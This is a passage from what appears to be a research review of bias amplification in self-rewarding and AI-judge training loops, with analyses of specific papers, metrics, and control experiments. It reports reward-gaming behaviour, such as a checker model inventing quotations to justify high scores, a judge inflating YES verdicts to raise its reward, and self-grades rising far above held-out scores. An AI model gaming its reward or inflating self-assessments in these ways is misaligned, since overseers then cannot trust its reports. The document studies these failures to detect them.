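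Self-bias in this sense combines self-preference with leniency, since a model that overrates everyone's work will also overrate its own. Xu and colleagues partly separated the two by using translations from a different system, which GPT-4 and Gemini underrated at first. After each model paraphrased them, its scores rose relative to the translations' quality, which had mostly declined.

No weights changed during refinement, so no policy was trained and the judge's preferences were the same at step 10 as at step 0. The answers moved towards whatever the judge overrated. Some increase in the recorded score is almost inevitable because the rule for accepting revisions counts only upward changes. If the scores contain random error, the recorded score rises even when quality doesn't change.

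The part that carries over to training is the effect of selection. Xu and colleagues also had three open models pick the best of several translations by their own scores, as a self-rewarding loop does before each DPO step:

| Samples to choose from | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The selected answers were more overrated when there were more to choose from. A judge with no systematic bias would show the same pattern. If its scores are true quality plus random error with the same spread as quality, the top-scored of four answers is overrated by 0.73 standard deviations of that error on average, and the top-scored of 32 by 1.46. A rising gap between the judge's score and true quality on selected answers is therefore weak evidence of growing self-preference. Running the same test on randomly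 sampled answers removes the effect of selection. In a training loop, the policy learns from the overrated answers, which could make its first drafts more like them. Xu and colleagues expected this shift but did not train a model to test it.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Tests for named biases can miss biases that nobody has named. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the side effect was overconfidence, which a length test would not have detected.

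*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) automated the search for unknown biases in a judge. It started with a library of seven known biases, and a larger "teacher" model rewrote the worse answer in each test pair to display one of them. The judge then chose between the answers and explained its choice, and when it chose wrongly, it had to elaborate on its explanation. The teacher read these explanations, proposed new biases and merged duplicates. The method then tested each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers, and added the successful ones to the library for the next pass.

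After up to four passes, the method had validated 14 to 48 biases per judge, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The rewriting raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 points.

The number of validated biases is much less reliable than the method. A candidate passed if the judge's error rate was higher on the rewritten pairs than on the originals by any amount, and the paper describes no significance threshold. A candidate with no real effect would therefore pass about half the time. The judge with the most biases, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, so it was close to guessing. If its verdicts before and after rewriting were unrelated, the difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and keeping only the increases would produce an average rise of about 2.3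 points from noise alone, compared with the reported 4.5 points. All the candidates also share one baseline, so if the error rate on the original pairs is low by chance, every candidate looks harmful.

Length may also explain much of the effect. In a check on two judges, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer and raised error rates by about 21 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to their original length, the increase was only 2.2 points. They conclude that length is not the main cause. But cutting an answer may also remove the passage that displayed the bias, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point increase was due to length. A separate check found that rewriting rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

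Counting the biases discovered in each round would be a poor way to track change, because the count depends heavily on the search. For Llama 3.1 8B, three different teacher models led to 29, 19 and 9 validated biases. For Mistral 7B, a single pass found 12 biases in a quarter of a dataset and 27 in all of it. It is safer to search the first and latest judges for biases, combine the two lists, and test both judges for every bias on the combined list, using pairs left out of the search.

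### False alarms

Testing many biases over many rounds produces some apparent changes by chance. Suppose a team tests 12 biases and compares each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 with round 1, which makes 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, the team should expect about two false alarms if nothing has changed. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%.

The three comparisons for each bias are not independent, because they all use the same round-1 score. If that score happens to be low by chance, rounds 2, 3 and 4 all appear to show an increase, and a single measurement error looks like a consistent pattern.

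The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false positive, whether or not the tests are independent. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Soumik applied it to 20 combinations of judge and debiasing method. Five had p-values below 0.05: two below 0.0001, then 0.0009, 0.0039 and 0.011. The third is below its threshold of 0.0028, but the fourth is above its threshold of 0.0029, so three effects remain significant. The paper reports three in some places and two in others, but its p-values support three.

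Correcting for 36 comparisons sets the strictest threshold at 0.0014, so detecting a change of a given size takes about twice as many test pairs as it would with a single comparison. Teams can reduce the number of pairs they need by running fewer tests. One test for a trend across all four rounds replaces three comparisons per bias and depends less on the round-1 score. If a team also names three biases in advance as its main concern, only three tests need correction. It can treat the other nine biases, and anything an automated search finds, as leads to check on new pairs.

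## Diversity and calibration as signs of drift

Tests for named biases find only the changes a team has thought to look for. Diversity and calibration are broader measures. Diversity is how much a policy's answers differ from one another, and calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Both can show that something is drifting without identifying what, and both can change for reasons unrelated to bias.

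### Measures of diversity

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences | Treats paraphrases as variety; falls as answers get longer |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in word sequences between each answer and the others; higher means less varied | Treats paraphrases as variety; rises with the number of answers compared |
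| Embedding spread | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the answers' meanings | Can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as an added "not" |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) | Can be high when different wordings lead to the same content |
| Branching factor | Exponential of the average entropy per token | Same as entropy; also shifts with answer length |

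We use the definition of distinct-n from *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) and the definition of self-BLEU from *Steered Not Stirred* (2026). Both measures can rank a less diverse set of answers above a more diverse one. Suppose one policy explains why a door sticks with "Damp air swells the wood" and "Humidity makes timber expand". All nine words are different, so distinct-1 is 1.0 and the overlap is zero. Another policy answers "Damp air swells the wood" and "Damp air rusts the hinges". Only seven of its ten words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.7. The first policy scores as more diverse, even though it gives only one explanation and the second gives two.

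Distinct-n falls as answers get longer, because common words recur. This is a particular problem in AI-feedback training, where a policy that grows more verbose will score lower even if its ideas are as varied as before. Comparing the same number of words in each round reduces this effect.

Entropy and the branching factor use the policy's own probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, the entropy is $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. Averaging $H$ over all positions gives $\bar H$, and the branching factor is $e^{\bar H}$, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. With four equally likely tokens, the branching factor is 4. If one of the four has probability 97% and the others 1% each, it is 1.18.

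*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares models before and after alignment training, such as RLHF. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A policy that has already had this training starts the loop with a branching factor close to the minimum of 1, so later rounds can lower it only slightly. Roe and colleagues also report the branching factor for their DPO cycles.

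### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A policy can give varied answers to one question and still treat all questions alike. For a numerical feature such as length, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within prompts}+\text{variance between prompt averages}$$

Suppose in round 1 a policy answers a simple question in 100 or 200 words and a hard one in 300 or 400. In round 4 it answers either one in 200 or 400 words.

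| | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Round 4 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The total variance in answer length falls by only a fifth, although the policy no longer adjusts length to the question. Diversity within prompts has quadrupled. When a policy puts every answer into the same template, the effect appears mainly as lower variance between prompts.

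If a policy's answers to the same prompt become nearly identical, the judge's biases have less to act on, and amplification may slow down.

Loops that generate their own prompts can also repeat themselves from round to round. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play training, in which a model writes the questions it trains on. It reports that in R-Zero, an earlier system, the share of new questions that an AI judge marked as duplicates of old ones rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds. Measuring diversity only within each round would miss this repetition.

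### Calibration and expected calibration error

A judge is well calibrated if people agree with about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. A policy is well calibrated if its confidence in its own answers matches how often they are correct. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, or estimate it from token probabilities or from how often repeated samples agree.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

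$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of predictions in bin $k$, $\text{acc}$ is the share that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. In an invented case, a judge gives the same confidence for every verdict:

| | Claimed confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Round 3 | 95% | 79% | 16 points |

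Accuracy has risen by a point, so an agreement score would suggest slight progress. Over 1,000 pairs, the judge's confidence implies 200 mistakes in round 0 and 50 in round 3, but the judge actually made 220 and 210. If the team trains only on verdicts with at least 90% confidence, it rejects every pair in round 0 and accepts every pair in round 3, including the 210 wrong ones. Without such a filter, overconfidence has no direct effect on DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers.

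The growing gap is also much easier to detect than the change in accuracy. Average confidence can be measured without human labels, so only the accuracy figure is noisy. With 200 labelled pairs in each round, the 14-point increase in the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. Detecting a one-point change in accuracy would take roughly 25,000 labelled pairs per round.

Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, noise in small samples always pushes it upwards. A perfectly calibrated judge with 200 verdicts spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100% would have an ECE of about 5 points by chance. ECE also ignores direction, so a judge that goes from 10 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident shows no change. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE solves both problems.

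Temperature scaling can lower ECE after training by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. This changes the confidence of each verdict but not the verdict itself, so the judge's biases remain. Fitting the constant and reporting ECE on the same examples also makes calibration look better than it is. *EpiCaR* (2026), a study of self-training for mathematical reasoning, fits the constant on 500 test questions and reports calibration on the rest.

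### When scores crowd at the top

A judge that scores answers on a scale can lose its ability to tell them apart. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 5, and its scores shift upwards between an early and a late round:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Late | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 4.75 |

The chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score is the sum of the squared shares of answers at each score. It rises from 22.5% to 66.5%, so about two-thirds of random pairs now tie. Good and excellent answers now both score 5. The late mean score is close to the one the Meta-Rewarding judge reached after two rounds.

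Averaging several gradings breaks many of these ties, but the remaining differences are small and may be mostly noise. Some training methods magnify them. GRPO subtracts the average score for a group of answers from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers score 4 and one scores 3, the lower one gets a value of −2.65, the same value it would get if it had scored 0. A one-point error by the judge therefore has as much influence on training as a complete failure by the policy. If all eight answers score 4, the group provides no training signal.

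### RecurSE: rising accuracy and a failing checker

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tracked both accuracy and score quality while a judge trained on its own assessments. The judge reads an answer and a list of rules, reasons about each rule and marks it YES or NO. A copy of the same model, called the checker, then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4. This score is the only reward, and the checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step. The loop trains no separate policy to write answers, and it updates continuously over 200 steps instead of in distinct rounds.

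The researchers tested the model every ten steps on 100 prompts with about 250 difficult rules, for which people had verified the correct verdicts. The correct checker score was 4 times the share of rules that the judge got right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy, difficult rules | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker gives the correct score | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
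| Checker's average error, in points | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Judge accuracy, all rules for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge accuracy, medical test (HealthBench) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the difficult rules while the checker got worse and accuracy fell on both broader tests. Checkers from late in training gave a 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score, and wrote longer explanations. This resembles growing leniency, but the paper describes these failures without counting them.

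To decide when to stop training, Liu and colleagues combined judge accuracy $A$ with the checker's average error as a share of the scale, $e$:

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

The checker's error counts twice because comparing two answers involves two scores, each of which may be wrong. The index peaked at 0.742 at step 130, with a 95% interval of 0.685 to 0.797. By the same formula it was about 0.70 at step 200, still inside that interval, so 100 prompts give only moderate evidence of a decline. The medical test is more convincing because it has 2,951 rules and was not used to choose the stopping point. On that test, both the judge and the checker peaked near step 130, and the checker's share of correct scores rose from 28.4% to 41.6% before falling to 35.1%.

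The warning was less useful for the other two models. Accuracy on the difficult rules ended lower than at the chosen checkpoint for both Qwen3.6-27B (77.0% to 75.6%) and Gemma 4 (61.1% to 59.6%). For Gemma, accuracy alone and the combined index both selected step 160. Only the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model finished with accuracy still rising while the checker declined.

Updating the checker also cannot fully explain the decline, because accuracy on the medical test fell even more in a run with a frozen checker, from 85.0% at the selected checkpoint to 76.0% at the end. Optimising against any imperfect checker for long enough may cause this kind of decline.

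In another of the paper's comparisons, a bias grew while accuracy barely changed. The researchers had the checker answer YES or NO, in the same format as the judge, instead of scoring from 0 to 4. Between steps 10 and 100, the judge's share of YES verdicts rose from 73.0% to 79.1% and its reward from 0.465 to 0.698, but its accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 73.0%. Because the judge and checker shared weights, training the judge to write YES more often also made the checker more likely to answer YES. With the 0-to-4 score, the judge's YES share fell slightly, from 70.7% to 69.5%, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. These accuracies seem to be averaged differently from those in the table, but the contrast between the two runs is clear.

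### Calibration over repeated self-improvement

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the confidence of two small models as they repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models' weights did not change between rounds. The models were Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

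Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were correct less often in the fifth round than in the first. According to the paper, self-improvement can create or amplify overconfidence, but some of the ECE values are hard to interpret. Llama 2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the other model's was higher. If an ECE of 0.7 came from overconfidence alone, the model could be right on at most 30% of the questions, while guessing would get 25% right. The token probabilities may therefore have been a poor measure of the models' confidence.

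The paper also tests when to correct calibration, but its account is inconsistent. The abstract recommends a correction after every round, while the results and conclusion favour a single correction after the last round. Correcting Llama 2 only at the start left it with a higher ECE than no correction at all, probably because later revisions shifted the confidence scores away from those used to fit the correction.

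Calibration does not have to deteriorate over rounds. *EpiCaR* trains a model on both its correct and incorrect attempts so that it learns to assess its own reasoning, and reports that accuracy and calibration typically stabilise after the third round. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made accurate self-assessment part of the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base answered open-ended prompts and predicted the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give its answers on each of five attributes. Over 15 cycles, one phase rewarded good answers and accurate predictions, and another trained only the predictions on GPT-5.4's actual scores.

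The average prediction error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points across the benchmarks, and answer quality stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the model learns to predict the scores of another AI judge, GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 overrates long answers, the model will overrate them too and still appear well calibrated. The improvement held when other judges rescored the answers, so it is less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-5.4 alone, but it could still reflect biases that the judges share.

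### Shrinking variety over repeated training

The best-known evidence that diversity falls over rounds comes from Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?* They first trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the datasets' reference solutions to problems in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Later rounds used the models' own answers, with supervised training on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation. They checked answers against an answer key, without an AI judge.

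Accuracy on the first attempt mostly rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 61.8% after the first round to a best of 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method. To measure diversity, the researchers drew 50 answers per problem from each round's Mistral model. They averaged distinct-n over sequences of one to five words, calculated embedding spread and counted how many of the equations in mathematical solutions were unique. All three measures fell over the rounds with every training method, though DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than supervised training.

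Diversity fell even among the correct answers, so the overall decline did not come only from the model giving fewer kinds of wrong answer. In a further test, the first-round model had up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed and a later model had solved. It eventually solved nearly all of them, which suggests that training had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

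*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) later found that the loss of variety can spread between questions. It counted the different final answers a model gave during reinforcement learning. The number fell below the base model's even on questions the model had never answered correctly, because success on some questions had made the model vary its answers less on others.

Diversity does not always shrink, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows models through successive stages of one training pipeline, not through rounds of a loop. The reasoning model lost most of its diversity in supervised training, while the instruction-following model lost most of its diversity in DPO. For the reasoning model, DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. The later reinforcement learning stage made its answers more varied in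 meaning on most tasks but more uniform in wording. Across the pipeline as a whole, word-level diversity held steady or rose while diversity of meaning fell.

### Whether these signs indicate bias

In the experiments with an answer key, diversity fell even though a judge's preferences could not have caused the decline. Those experiments did not test for named biases such as length, so some may have grown unnoticed. Diversity can also fall while a named bias stays the same. Suppose a policy at first adds a summary to half of its answers to each prompt. Later, it adds a summary to all its answers for half of the prompts and to none for the rest. The overall share of answers with a summary is 50% both times, but answers to the same prompt no longer vary in whether they include one.

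The opposite case is just as simple. If a policy adds summaries to a growing share of its answers, the entropy of that choice rises until the share reaches half and then falls:

| Share of answers with a summary | Entropy | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.38 |

The policy becomes more diverse as the bias grows from 10% to 50%. At 90%, its diversity is back to its starting level, so comparing its diversity in only the first and last rounds would show no change.

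Calibration has the same limits. In the invented case above, the judge could have given almost exactly the same verdicts in round 3 as in round 0, but with more confidence. Its scores on every named-bias test would then be practically unchanged, even though the gap grew by 14 points.

A biased judge can also be perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and a judge reports 80% confidence every time. It is right 95% of the time when the longer answer is better and 65% when the shorter one is. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, but it picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs. Splitting the verdicts by which answer the judge picked reveals the miscalibration. The judge is right 73% of the time when it picks the longer answer (7 points overconfident) and 93% when it picks the shorter one (13 points underconfident). A team can run this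 split on labels it already has, for any feature it can measure.

### Early warnings

The signs differ in how much they cost and in what a team should check next.

| Sign | Needs human labels | Possible problem | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt become more alike | No | Preference pairs carry less information | Read a sample of pairs; test the judge for position bias |
| Answers to different prompts become more alike | No | A template or style is spreading | Measure length and formatting by prompt type |
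| The judge's scores tie more often | No | Scores are crowding at one end of the scale | Compare scores with human ratings of current answers |
| Confidence rises | No | Overconfidence | Label about 200 current pairs |
| Overconfidence grows for one kind of answer | Yes | The judge increasingly favours that feature | Run the matching named-bias test |

The tie rate and average confidence are the easiest signs to track, because the training loop already produces the scores they require. Ties are also the most direct warning, since each extra tie is either dropped from the training data or decided by noise. Falling diversity is the least specific sign. It accompanied rising accuracy in every training method that Wu, Li and Liu tried, so a team that stopped training whenever diversity fell would also stop many runs that were still improving. Diversity is more useful for deciding which answers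 to read. For example, if it falls mainly across prompts, a reader can compare answers to unrelated questions, look for a phrase, structure or opinion they have come to share, and build a test for that specific bias.

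## Comparison runs that separate the possible causes

When the judge is updated each round, the average score it gives usually rises from round to round. The policy may be writing better answers, but the judge may also have started giving higher scores in general, or to this policy's style in particular. The scores logged during training cannot separate these explanations, because both models change at once and each judge scores only the policy from its own round.

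### Scoring every policy with every judge

Crossed evaluation separates these effects without any further training. The team saves the policy and the judge after every round. Each saved policy answers the same prompts once, and every saved judge then scores all the answers. In an invented example with two rounds, the average scores out of 10 are:

| | P0 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
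| J1 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| J2 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

P0 and J0 are the policy and the judge before training. The training log contains only the diagonal, where the score goes from 6.0 to 7.0 to 7.9. The total rise of 1.9 points has three parts:

- The policy accounts for 0.6. J0 gives P0 6.0 and P2 6.6, and J0 is the same judge both times.
- A more lenient judge accounts for 0.9. P0's answers are the same texts in every row, but J0 gives them 6.0 and J2 gives them 6.9.
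- The judge's growing taste for this policy's answers accounts for 0.4. J2 puts P2 1.0 points above P0, while J0 puts it only 0.6 above.

The same split works for each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, as J0 scores it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leniency towards P0's answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Taste for this policy's answers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rise in the training log | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

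J0's scores for the policy almost stopped rising after round 1. The rest of the steady improvement in the log came from changes in the judge.

Leniency is the largest part but probably the least harmful to training, because raising every score equally leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A preference the judge has developed for certain features can change which answer ranks highest, if the policy's answers to the same prompt differ in those features.

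The 0.6 in this split comes from J0's scores, and J0 may itself favour long answers. Scored by J2, the policy gained 1.0, so a team should publish the whole table and not just one split. The 0.4 is also ambiguous, because J2 might have learned to recognise real improvements that J0 misses. Human ratings of P0 and P2 would help settle this, as would an extra column for an outside model whose answers people rate about as highly as P2's. J2 scores P2 1.3 points higher than J0 does. If J2 also scores the outside model 1.3 points higher than J0 does, it probably rewards good answers in general. If that difference is only 0.9, the remaining 0.4 is specific to this policy.

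Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, ran a crossed evaluation on a related problem. Their system repeatedly rewrites the program that tells a language model how to shop in a simulated online store, leaving all model weights unchanged. It keeps a new version if a frozen judge scores it higher. They compared two judges, one that followed a fixed rubric and one they had refined on labelled examples. After 40 rounds, the true reward, which the search did not use, averaged 0.697 with the rubric judge and 0.780 with the refined judge.

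Each judge then chose among the programs saved from both judges' searches. The refined judge picked the best program available every time, but the best programs from the rubric judge's searches averaged only 0.705. Better selection therefore closes about 10% of the gap. The other 90% arose during the searches, because the two judges' scores and comments led to different programs.

The crossed scores also give weak evidence of overfitting. The refined judge's average error in predicting the reward was 0.168 on programs from the other judge's searches and 0.184 on programs from its own. The rubric judge's errors were almost equal, at 0.225 and 0.224. A search tends to find programs that its judge overrates, which would explain the refined judge's larger error on programs from its own searches, although the two sets of programs also differ in quality.

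Rescoring saved answers can therefore miss most of a judge's influence in a loop. Measuring the rest requires new runs.

### Self-grades and held-out scores

Many teams have only one column of outside scores to compare with the log. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far the two can diverge. In this benchmark, language models build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. Each model writes its own tests, revises its agent and keeps a revision only if its own grade for the agent rises. This procedure optimises the agents without training any weights.

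For Claude Opus 4.8, the self-grade rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while the score on the benchmark's held-out tests rose by 3.2. The figures cover 24 revisions in 13 builds. Srivastava and colleagues excluded eight other builds whose self-grade reached its ceiling at the first step. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so the self-grade was a fair guide to direction. In six other revisions, the self-grade rose but the held-out score did not change.

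The builder's tests were small, with a median of 7.5 examples across all models, and often easy. A point on them is therefore not equivalent to a point on the held-out tests, so we can't conclude that the builder inflated its grades fivefold. A single build on the invoice task gained 54.9 points by its own grade and none on the held-out tests, and without it the average self-graded gain falls to about 13.7 points. The held-out graders are also partly language models. A crossed evaluation, which applies the builder's final tests to its first version, would show how much of the gain came from changes in the tests.

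### The comparison runs

Each training comparison changes one part of the loop and keeps everything else the same, including prompts, number of pairs and training steps.

| Run | Change to the main loop | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | The first judge scores every round | The judge changed |
| Reset policy | Every round starts from the initial weights | The bias built up in the policy's weights |
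| One long round | The initial policy writes all the answers, for the same total training | The policy simply trained for longer |
| Human or gold labels | People or a gold model rank the answers | The judge's bias caused the growth |
| Random labels | A coin toss decides which answer wins | The growth needs no preference at all |
| Repeated seeds | Only the random numbers change | Chance |

If the policy's bias grows just as fast with a **frozen judge** as with one that is updated, changes in the judge did not cause the growth. This control has to freeze everything that affects the score, including the judge's weights, scoring prompt, grading criteria, worked examples and sampling settings. In *EvoLM* (2026), the judge's weights stay fixed, but a second model that writes the judge's grading criteria trains along with the policy, so the judge's standards can still change.

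**Reset policy.** This run tests whether the bias has to build up in the policy's weights. Whether the policy was reset strongly affected the results of both Roe and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues. An updated judge can still carry the bias past a reset, so a team can also freeze the judge, which leaves the previous policy's answers as the only way for the bias to carry over.

Several rounds involve more training than one, and longer training can increase a bias without any feedback between rounds. A single long round controls for this. For the Self-Rewarding experiment, it would train the first model once on 10,906 pairs, the total for both rounds, made from that model's own answers and grades. If the resulting model's answers were as long as the final model's, repeating the rounds would have added nothing to length. If the main loop replaces DPO's reference model after each round, the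 long run should replace it at the same steps.

**Human or gold labels.** If the bias grows as much when people or a gold model rank the answers, the AI judge's particular faults did not cause the growth. People may share the bias, or better answers may really have more of the feature. Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 70 or 160 million. In a few tasks the judge can be exact. In one task used by Teng and colleagues, a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the refined judge computes the overlap from the block's position. Starting from an untrained program, the search covered 62% of the target with a rubric judge and 77% with the exact judge, so judging error cannot explain the remaining 23%.

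A **random-label run** picks the preferred answer in each pair by coin toss. When the policy equals its reference, the DPO gradients for a pair's two possible labels are exact opposites, so they cancel on average. No feature should then grow systematically, and any change is noise or a by-product of the procedure. Only the order within each pair should be random, so if the main loop pairs the judge's highest- and lowest-scored answers, this run should use the same pairs.

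### A fixed judge against a moving one

Stranges and Yang (2026) compared three of these conditions directly in *What Is Missing*. They trained Llama 3 8B with online DPO, which generates and judges new answers continuously instead of in separate rounds. The judge wrote a short note on what each answer lacked, and a separate text-embedding model scored the answer by how similar in meaning it was to the note. An answer that lacked nothing got the maximum score.

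The fixed judge was a frozen copy of the initial model, and the moving judge was the policy with its current weights. Of two further runs, one used random labels and the other used ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model with the initial one on 1,000 prompts.

| Run | Win rate against the initial model | Change in training loss | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
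| Random labels | 49.9% | −0.0011 | −61 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 50.1% | −0.0020 | −45 |
| Moving judge | 51.3% | −0.0033 | −53 |
| Fixed judge | 52.0% | −0.0059 | −107 |

The win rates are too imprecise to rank the judges. Each is based on 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Stranges and Yang report that the differences are not statistically significant. Detecting a true gap of 0.7 points between the fixed and the moving judge would take about 80,000 prompts per run, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

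The random-label run is the most informative part of the experiment. Entropy fell by 61 with random labels, more than with the moving judge or the numerical ratings. Without that run, a reader could have attributed the moving judge's fall of 53 to the judge's preferences. Only the fixed judge's fall of 107 clearly exceeds the random baseline. No repeated seeds are reported, so even that result could be due to chance.

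Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a fixed judge trains the policy better because its standards stay stable. A lower loss is consistent with this, but the loss measures only how well the policy fits the labels from its own run, and the two judges produced different labels. Stranges and Yang also did not track any named bias, so their experiment can't show whether a moving judge amplifies one. Scoring both final policies with both judges would have taken little extra work.

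### Results that would establish compounding

A bias compounds through the judge if a more biased judge makes the policy more biased, and the more biased policy then makes the next judge more biased. Freezing the judge prevents the policy from influencing it. To keep the judge's bias from reaching the policy, the team lets the judge keep updating but balances the training pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have the feature equally often. The policy's bias should then stay level, and the team checks whether the judge's bias still grows.

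Suppose the feature is an unrequested summary at the end of an answer. The table gives the increase per round in the log-odds that the policy adds such a summary. Every round uses the same number of pairs and steps.

| Updated judge | Frozen judge | Judge's bias with balanced pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Stays level | Compounding through the judge |
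| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Grows as before | The judge drifts for an unrelated reason |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | Either | Compounding through the policy's own answers |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Either | Accumulation, or convergence on a distant target |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 | Either | Persistence |

Growing increments together with a constant push from the frozen judge have two possible explanations. One is compounding, in which the policy's own bias contributes to the growth. The other is that changes in the retrained judge's training data make it favour summaries a little more each round, whatever the policy does. The run with balanced pairs distinguishes the two.

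A bias can also compound when the judge is frozen. If the policy adds summaries to 10% of its answers, two random answers to a prompt will differ in whether they have a summary 18% of the time. At 30%, they differ 42% of the time, so more pairs reflect the judge's preference for summaries and the next step is larger. The effect reverses once more than half of the answers have a summary. A team can check for this effect by using the same number of pairs that differ in this way in every round.

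Papers often report only the last round. In the table's first two rows, the log-odds rise by 1.6 with an updated judge and by 0.9 with a frozen judge, a gap of 0.7. If 10% of answers contain a summary at the start, 35% do at the end with the updated judge and 21% with the frozen one. This final gap is equally consistent with compounding and with a judge that drifts on its own. It is also consistent with accumulation, in which the updated judge adds a constant extra amount each round. If a paper compares only the initial and final models, persistence is possible too, since the whole increase may have come in round 1.

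A more direct test changes the starting bias on purpose. The team makes three copies of the policy, as similar as possible except that they add summaries to 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers, and trains each for one round. If the bias accumulates, all three copies shift by the same amount in log-odds. If it compounds, the 30% copy shifts most, and if it converges, that copy shifts least. The test takes one round per copy instead of a long series, but the extra training used to install the habit may change the model in other ways, so another copy with an unrelated habit is a useful control.

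### Seeds as the unit of replication

Scoring more answers does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose about 20% of answers have a summary, and this share varies across repeated runs of the loop with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Runs | Answers scored per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 40,000 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2.0 points |

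Scoring 100 times as many answers barely helps, while five runs cut the error by more than half.

Teng and colleagues ran five independent searches per judge. The gap of 0.083 in true reward is about 2.5 standard errors when each search counts as one replication, which is borderline with five runs on each side. Counting each of the 500 tasks in a search as a separate replication would have made the same gap look overwhelming. On tasks not used in the search, the gap was 0.091, or about 3.4 standard errors, which is stronger evidence.

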